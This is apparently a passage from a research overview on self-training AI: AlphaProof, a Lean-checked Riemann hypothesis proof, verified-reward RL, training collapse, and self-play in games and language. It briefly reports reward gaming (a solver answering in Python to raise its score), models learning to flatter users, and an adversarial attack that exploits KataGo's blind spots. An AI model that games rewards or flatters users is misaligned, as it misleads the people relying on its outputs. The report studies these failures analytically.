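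Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training loop.

1. Translate. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, turns about a million problems written by people into formal statements.
2. Search. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement by searching over possible steps in Lean.
3. Check. Lean accepts or rejects the result.
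4. Train. The accepted proofs and disproofs become training data for the network that guides the search.
5. Repeat, with harder problems now within reach.

Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem. Many of the translations must have been wrong, but the translator doesn't have to be reliable as long as the proof checker is. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it.

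AlphaZero started from random parameters, whereas AlphaProof started from a network trained on code and mathematical text, and then on roughly 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. The million problems, a second large human contribution, gave AlphaProof a range of subjects and difficulties that it did not have to invent. Pu and colleagues' proposer had great difficulty producing such a range in self-play.

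For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. A language model wrote many variations of the target problem, such as special cases or simpler versions, and AlphaProof ran its usual training loop on those. If the target is an inequality for all positive numbers, for example, a variation might be the same inequality with two of the numbers equal, and the trick that proves it may also work on the target. Each success shifts the network towards methods that suit the target problem.

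At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems, which were about counting and arrangement. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

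The result showed that AlphaZero's method can work outside games when a proof checker replaces a game's rules. It came from a competition whose problems have short solutions and resemble the training problems. Nature Asia reports that the researchers noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Schaul's example of an ideal closed system was one that eventually proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a precise limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*,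 the proof has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The proof was too long for anyone to read in a day, but computers could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Because Lean can't tell whether a formal statement expresses the famous problem or an easier one, the communities also compared the theorem with the expert-vetted version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and found that they matched exactly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumptions.

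By his own account, Alpöge steered the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and then guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. The argument was modelled on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a branch of mathematics where calculus techniques are available. Those techniques don't work on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced them with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed. Claude proposed √X transformations for a sum of length X, or a thousand for a sum of length one million.

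From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He credits it with tens of surprising steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Claude therefore did much more than fill in details, but Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction.

Other outside work contributed too. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes that result, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", as an important stepping stone. The Lean code builds on Mathlib and uses published theorems. AI work in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also built on other people's work. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

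Much less is public about the model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement did not name the version of Claude, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. So it is unclear how much of Claude's skill came from self-training with a proof checker and how much from human mathematics.

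Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an earlier, partly comparable attempt, in which an employee simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding bound on how many of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's intermediate result or a better model may have contributed to the success in November, but there is no public evidence that separates their effects.

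A person chose the target and the route, and new mathematics came from another company partway through, so this was not a closed loop. It may not have been self-training either, because a model can work with a mathematician to search for a proof without any change to its parameters. AlphaProof, by contrast, updated its network on the proofs it found.

The proof shows how far a search can go when a machine checks every step. In ordinary mathematics, an argument this long would be nearly worthless, because nobody could read it all and one undetected mistake could invalidate everything after it. Because Lean checked each step, Claude could build on thousands of earlier results without carrying errors forward. The same checking lets a self-training system add its own proofs to its training data for as long as it keeps finding them.

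A checker doesn't test whether a proof explains anything, however. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and that the real figure is about 60,000.

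A computer can at least measure a proof's length. Within five days, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and it passed the same checks. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is harder to finish. Its second draft has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove itself.

People also disagree about what the proof implies for other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to extend to anything one can definitely test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Both could be right, since many of the fast, exact tests come from abstract domains.

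### Does a verified reward add ability?

A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins, so training it further with a verifier might enable it to solve new problems, or might only make it reliably give answers it used to give occasionally, as intrinsic rewards tend to do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that training on verified rewards sharpens abilities the base model already has. They compared base models with their trained versions on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually solved more problems when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model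 led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

A simple example shows how this seemingly paradoxical pattern can arise. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts, and training leaves it solving 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 60%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would solve about 99 problems and the trained model would still solve 60. Training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

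Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the solutions were not new to them. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve, but that brings in knowledge from outside the model.

In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier experiments had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep training stable, they penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts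 it had.

However, the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training lowered its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both report that training narrowed the range of familiar mathematics problems a model could solve, and ProRL also reports that training widened the range of unfamiliar tasks it could do.

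Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this explanation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Training on easier problems added nothing, and the model had no successes to learn from when the problems were too hard.

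Results from 2026 also suggest that the choice of training problems matters. Bailey and colleagues' Lean prover trained on simpler theorems aimed at its target problems, and it solved targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never did. These successes were counted across the whole training run, so they aren't directly comparable with the final model's pass@k. Still, training with the same checker gave different results with different problems, so no single answer covers all training with verified rewards.

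### What pass@k can and cannot settle

Pass@k is good at detecting when training has reduced the variety of a model's solutions. If a base model solves a problem in 50 of 1,000 attempts and its trained version never does, training has clearly made the model less likely to find that solution. Pass@k is much less reliable as evidence that a base model "already had" an ability.

Guessing is one reason, and not only on multiple-choice questions. Answers on the AIME, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked one at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer with probability

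1 − (999/1000)^1024 ≈ 0.64.

Real models don't guess evenly, but at such large k, a correct final answer is still weak evidence of valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the base models' solutions to hard problems, and found valid reasoning in most of them. They also included programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. But another language model judged the reasoning, which is less certain than checking answers with a verifier.

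Failure is also hard to interpret. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row might still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve everything. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's first network played at random and would eventually have produced every winning game, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. Whether a base model already has an ability therefore depends on how many attempts one is willing to count, and beyond some number, an eventual success is no longer evidence of ability.

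Long tasks make the distinction between sharpening and new ability even less clear. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It completes the proof with probability 0.9^100, or about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.99, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could usually do already, but it can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before.

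Yue and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that a short run of reinforcement learning on familiar problems will expand what a model can solve, but it doesn't establish a limit on self-training with a verifier. The more relevant evidence about such a limit is whether a system can keep finding problems at the edge of its ability, check its solutions and remain stable as it learns from them.

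### When learning fails under a correct check

Training on checked rewards can also be unstable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on competitive programming tasks. A program ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not. The share of solutions that worked rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell to almost zero by update 200.

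The score itself collapsed on the same kind of task and with the same check, so this was not reward hacking. In Lin's account, early training strengthens useful habits from pretraining, while later training narrows the model around fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrites its broader programming skills.

The learning rule makes this possible. REINFORCE, the simple method Lin used, raises the probability of sampled solutions in proportion to their reward. It estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, and the direction of that update is right only for small changes to the current model. A series of updates can therefore make the model worse even when every solution was judged correctly. As the model's attempts become more alike, they also provide less information about what else might work.

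The 200-update experiment was a single run, which Lin used to illustrate the shape of the collapse. The main experiments repeated the training from several random seeds, in chains of ten runs with 20 updates each. Each run started from the model produced by the previous one. The same rise and fall appeared within these runs, usually with the drop near update 17. The table shows the 7B model's results at the end of the chain.

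| Method | Working solutions at the end | 95% interval | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with CARE | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

CARE checks each run after it ends, then keeps the result, returns to an earlier version or tries a shorter run. It made no clear difference on the 7B model, but raised the final score from 4.9% to 9.5% on a 3B model, where training was more fragile. Early stopping instead starts each run from the best version in the previous one and ends it three updates after the point where the previous run peaked.

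GRPO is a different learning rule that compares each attempt's reward with the average across attempts at the same problem. With GRPO, models kept more of each run's gains into the next run, but the typical fall from a run's peak to its end was about 17 percentage points, the same as with REINFORCE. Adding early stopping to GRPO helped in two of three chains, and the third collapsed in its last run.

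The intervals are wide and several overlap, so the table does not show which remedy is best. It is better evidence that none of them removes the problem. A small test on a different model, Gemma-3-4B, ended the same way, with a peak of 32.8% and a final score of zero.

Lin also failed with a more obvious remedy, penalising the 7B model for moving away from a reference model. This should preserve its earlier skills, but the success rate still fell from a peak of 100% to 7% by the end of the first 50-update run. Lin's explanation is that the penalty tied later runs to already damaged models. That may explain why those runs failed to recover, but not why the first run collapsed, since its reference was the original model.

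In another test, Lin resumed training from different points in the 200-update run. Starting from the peak, the model finished 20 updates later with 81% of its solutions working, but starting from update 150, it finished with none working. The averages over each run were much closer, at 27% and 24%. Individual readings evidently vary a great deal, so comparing the end points exaggerates the difference.

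ProRL used a similar kind of penalty and kept improving over a run ten times longer, so collapse is not inevitable over this number of updates. But ProRL also used a different learning rule, regularly renewed its reference model and trained on far more varied problems, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different result. Wang and colleagues found that Absolute Zero also declined in a long run, which suggests that Lin's case is not isolated.

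With a verifier, though, a developer can usually see the collapse happening, whereas rewards based on agreement do not reveal it. A program can test every new version on held-out problems, and the developer can return to the best one.

### Gaps that self-play leaves in Go

A system can also pass all its checks and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from whether it won, and eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

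Human amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Giving KataGo much more time to search reduced the losses but did not stop them. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without computer help.

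Schaul's coverage condition explains how this could happen. Self-play mostly produces positions that two copies of the same program would reach. If neither copy tends to build or attack these rings, few training games contain one, and the network's estimates for them remain poor even though the rules would have scored such games correctly. Search does not fully compensate, because it relies on the same poor estimates until it looks far enough ahead to see the capture.

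In theory, self-play is guaranteed to lead to optimal play in competitive games only under certain conditions, such as enough exploration of every relevant position. In practice, a program can become stronger than any human long before it meets those conditions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the weakness and trained a new attacker against each.

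| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions that contain the trap | 91% |
| Repeatedly training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a vision transformer | 78% |

Retraining protected KataGo against attacks it had already been trained on. The new attackers mostly found variations of the same attack, so KataGo had learned to recognise particular traps but not how to handle rings of stones in general.

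The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make it hard to recognise a ring that crosses the whole board. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had a similar weakness after self-play. This suggests that the training data is a cause, though there may be others.

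The first two defences both widen the range of positions the program trains on, but they get those positions from different sources. Hand-made positions draw on something people noticed, so they bring in information from outside the system. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can find positions without that help, since it needs only the rules and a copy of the program to play against. A self-training system can therefore search for its own gaps, but in these experiments a newly trained attacker still found more after the defence had finished training.

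KataGo's training covered more than enough of the game for it to play well against ordinary opponents, but not enough for it to beat every opponent, including one that had studied its mistakes. Its self-play results did not show this gap.

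## What happens to self-training in language, conventions and art

A model that trains by talking to copies of itself may develop a dialect that people find hard to understand. The most careful tests use games that have an exact score but require players to share conventions.

### Negotiating agents that drifted from English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they don't record the same deal. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a small network to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score.

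The study by Lewis and colleagues is often cited for the claim that agents trained against each other abandon human language. However, they mention only in a single sentence that updating both agents led to divergence from human language, and they give no measurements. To prevent this, they froze one agent as a copy of the imitation model and trained only the other, with one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agents they then tested wrote mostly fluent English.

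These agents still adapted to their partner in a way that didn't carry over to people. Some versions also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a message.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, looking ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
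| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, looking ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 1.7 points against the imitation model but did not raise them against people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand until their partner gave in. The imitation model usually did, but people often walked away, even though this meant losing their own points.

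### Private conventions in Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the underlying problem with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs settle on different levers, match about one time in nine, and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which any two strangers could pick out, but agents trained through self-play never choose it because it scores less during training.

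The researchers then used ordinary self-play to train 12 agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

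Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so what is blue to one may be red to the other. A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32. Adding a side task of predicting which cards were playable raised it to 22.07, although the side task without other-play had reached 17.65.

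Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, each of whom played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with closely related agents from other training runs, so playing well with unfamiliar programs did not guarantee playing well with people.

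Other-play uses no human games, but the researchers had to specify which features of Hanabi were interchangeable. It also can't teach an agent the conventions people have settled on, such as which word means "hat".

### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all of them move at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version players can't send messages, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. A player's score depends on the square of the number of centres they hold, and seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

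In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play and compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

- One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%.
- One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.
- One DORA among six copies from a different DORA run scored 7.5%, or 3.2% with the two runs swapped.

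DORA played well within its own conventions, which differed from those of human players and even from those of another DORA agent. Yet in a two-player version of Diplomacy, the same method beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after correcting for luck.

Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss avoid the problem because optimal strategies from different training runs remain optimal against each other. Let v be the score that the first player can guarantee. An optimal strategy for the first player earns at least v against any opponent, and an optimal strategy for the second player holds any opponent to at most v. When the two strategies meet, the result is therefore exactly v, even if they have never played each other before. Cooperation offers no such guarantee. Two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they will crash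 if they choose differently. The guarantee also fails with seven players, since two of them can gain by working together against a third.

The guarantee covers only optimal play, which DORA had not reached. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program to exploit the two-player DORA, and it won about 90% of the time, much as an attacker later did against KataGo.

In a second study, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human play. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

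expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where a model trained to imitate human games supplies the standard of human play, and λ sets how much departures from it cost. When the planning process settles, the probability of each move is approximately proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ),

where τ is how often people would make the move and Q is its expected score.

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and B is worth 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1 the agent plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it plays B 65% of the time. If the two moves were equally good, the agent would play each as often as people do, whatever λ is. So the agent follows human custom when choosing between equally good conventions, but a higher reward can still lead it away from custom where people make mistakes.

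The researchers tested their agents against a mix of programs, then in 200 games with 62 people. Each of those games had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

| Agent | Role of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and source of the moves considered in self-play | 20% | Not tested |
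| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus, two versions | Penalty for departing from human play throughout | 28–29% | 26–27% |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error in games with people, about 4 points, are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players or even BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's score in those games was about average, which is poor only for a program that dominates games among its own copies.

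DNVI is the most informative case for language models because, like them, it started from human data. It first learned from human games and then trained freely by self-play, and its moves became less and less like people's. Keeping the agent compatible with people required human data to influence training throughout, not only at the start.

### Self-play that helped with human partners

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, by Liao, Tomlin and Klein, provides the best evidence on the other side. They returned to the negotiation game with a much stronger starting model, GPT-3.5. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and they fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They used no human dialogues in the main experiment.

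A small change to the reward gives three versions of the game. If a player's own items are worth X and the partner's are worth Y, the player receives X + λY. With λ = 0, each player cares only about their own items, as in the original game, which is only partly competitive because both need a deal. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive. The team then hired 60 people online to play 1,175 games with models from the first two versions.

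| Game | Partner | Score before self-play | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly competitive (maximum 10) | A copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Partly competitive | A person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | A copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | A person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores when playing with people rose sixfold in one game and 2.5-fold in the other. This contradicts the simple prediction that cooperative self-play produces agents that can play well only with their own copies.

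The large multiples partly reflect how badly GPT-3.5 started. At first it reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games, and it often failed because it invented items or broke the rules. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* attributes almost all of the gain to completing more games. In the partly competitive version, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%, but scores in those completed games did not improve from round to round. The model had learned to follow the instructions and keep track of the items, but not to negotiate better.

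Self-play helped much less when the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on dialogues written by GPT-4. The cooperative score with people rose from 11.0 to 11.7, then fell to 10.5 in the third round. In the main experiment, the score also peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

Self-training failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, even though the theoretical guarantees are strongest there. The model got better at reaching deals with a copy of itself but no better at playing against GPT-4. One reason may be that fully rational players gain nothing from talking in such a game, since any message that helps one player hurts the other.

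Several differences could explain why these results are so much better than those in Hanabi. GPT-3.5 could already use English, and ten rounds may have been too few to change how it did so. The reward also came from the game, which required each side to submit an exact count of books, hats and balls, so a model that began to misinterpret the words would usually lose points. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that drift depends on how long training lasts and how firmly the language is tied to human use, but they don't show that the improvement would have lasted through a hundred rounds.

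### Passing texts and images from model to model

A model's habits can also accumulate without any training. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, asked it for a new version, gave that version to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software measured each version's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

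They looked for attractors, values that the texts approach wherever they start. For each property they fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward an attractor, I/(1 − s), and the value approaches it faster when s is closer to zero. For example, with I = 8 and s = 0.2, the attractor is 10. A text that starts with a difficulty of 20 ends the first chain at 12, and another 50 passes would bring it to 10.4.

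Perez and colleagues found such a point in every combination they tried. The pull toward it was weakest when the models only had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it freely. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The result of a single pass could be misleading. In one condition, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine passes Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

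Images lose their variety even more visibly. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture, the second model described it, and the description became the next prompt. After 100 cycles, each of the 700 runs had settled into what the researchers call "visual elevator music": one of about 12 stock subjects, such as a lighthouse in a storm or a palatial interior.

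Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports the same pattern across four image generators and four describing models, even with longer prompts and more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the images sometimes jumped to a different stock subject after several hundred cycles. Hintze attributes much of the effect to the training photographs, since the subjects the models share are the ones people like to photograph. The descriptions probably contribute too, because they leave out most of a picture and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is most typical.

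These experiments measure a model's preferences by letting a small bias build up until it is obvious. They can't show what training would do, because the models never changed and would return to their original behaviour if the prompt were cleared. In self-training, the model would learn from the lighthouses and become more likely to draw one whatever the prompt, which could make the narrowing faster and harder to reverse. But a training loop can also select its data or mix in older work, and these loops did neither. The images and texts also had no purpose they could fail to achieve, unlike a negotiation.

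### Self-play on open-ended requests

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both to write requests (as the "proposer") and to answer them (as the "solver"), without any requests from people. The solver wrote several answers to each request, and a separate reward model scored them. The solver received a higher reward for answers that scored above the average for that request, and the proposer received a higher reward when that average was low, so the proposer learned to write requests that the solver handled badly.

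In some early runs this degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which raised its score but didn't help users. They therefore added a quality score of up to seven points, awarded by a frozen copy of the original model. Two points are for a clear request, and the rest are for a response that is understandable, complete, well organised and likely to please the user. The proposer and the solver both receive this score, so the proposer no longer gains from writing gibberish.

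They tested the new model on AlpacaEval, a set of requests, and had GPT-4o decide whether its answers were better than the original model's. An unchanged model would win about a third of the comparisons and tie another third. For comparison, they also trained the original model on Alpaca, a set of requests that an older OpenAI model had generated from a small number of human-written examples.

| Training | Wins, starting from the original model | Wins, starting after training on the Alpaca requests |
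|---|---|---|
| Alpaca requests only | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play matched training on the Alpaca requests almost exactly, so this model didn't need a ready-made set of requests to improve. The result doesn't show how self-play compares with training on requests written by people. The additional gain from 40.9% to 43.1% is less certain. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so the gain amounts to about 18 more wins, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. About 14 of those wins came from a subset of 80 conversational questions, while results on another subset, of typical chatbot requests, got worse. The drop to 40.0% without the quality score is also too small to mean much by itself. The nonsense in the early runs is better evidence that the quality score mattered.

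Rewarding the proposer for difficulty can produce requests that are readable but impossible, and these may be of little use for training. After 500 updates, one request was for an explanation of how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank. After 1,500, another was for a working programming language in under 1,000 characters.

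The solver's submarine design gave the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. None of the seven points is directly about whether an answer is true, so a confident, well-organised mistake can score highly.

Human judgement entered through the reward model, which had learned from preference data. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model limits how good the solver can become. They report that training with the quality score could run "effectively, indefinitely", which means that it did not break down, not that the model kept improving.

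### Rubrics, pairwise judges and who scores the gains

Other researchers have focused on the judge. *SCOPE*, mentioned earlier, scores writing and research answers against a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and reported better results on open-ended tasks and a less mechanical style. Its models also learned to open by praising the user's question or their own answer, and the researchers had to write more rules to stop this.

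A rubric breaks a vague judgement into smaller ones, which makes it harder for a judge to reward an answer for one impressive feature. But a rubric covers only what its author thought to include, so an essay can meet every criterion for structure, evidence and tone and still be dull.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) replaces the score with a comparison. The model writes several answers to a prompt, one of them becomes the reference, and each of the others earns a reward if a judge prefers it to the reference. The standard rises as the model improves, but it is only relative. If every answer in the batch becomes more sentimental, the judge can still choose winners, and the comparisons won't show the shift.

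The evidence for these methods differs in kind from the evidence in the games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein's model scored 11.6 with people, who had to understand it well enough to agree on a deal. The AlpacaEval gains, by contrast, are based on GPT-4o's judgements, and the leaderboard success of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model was also based on a model's judgements. Such judgements are useful evidence when they track what readers think, but a system trained to score well with one model may score well with another for the same bad reasons. Even in a game with an exact score, Lewis and colleagues' negotiators gained 1.7 points against a model of a person and none against actual people.

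### Similar models, similar tastes

Using a different model as the judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. In Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a vote among five models worked because independently trained models seldom made the same error. Language models' judgments seem to be much less independent in matters of taste.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared how dozens of models answered them. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from different companies mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. The study also gathered 25 human ratings for each answer in a set. Models used as judges matched these ratings less well where people disagreed.

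A judge that scores one answer at a time can make this worse even if all its scores are fair. If it gives the river 8 points and the weaver 7.9, both are acceptable, but training to maximise the score will eventually produce the river every time. Keeping both requires rewarding the variety of a whole set of answers, and someone then has to decide how much variety justifies a slightly lower average score.

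Research proposals are similarly hard to judge, because nobody can check immediately which idea will turn out well. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so even the best model was not far above chance.

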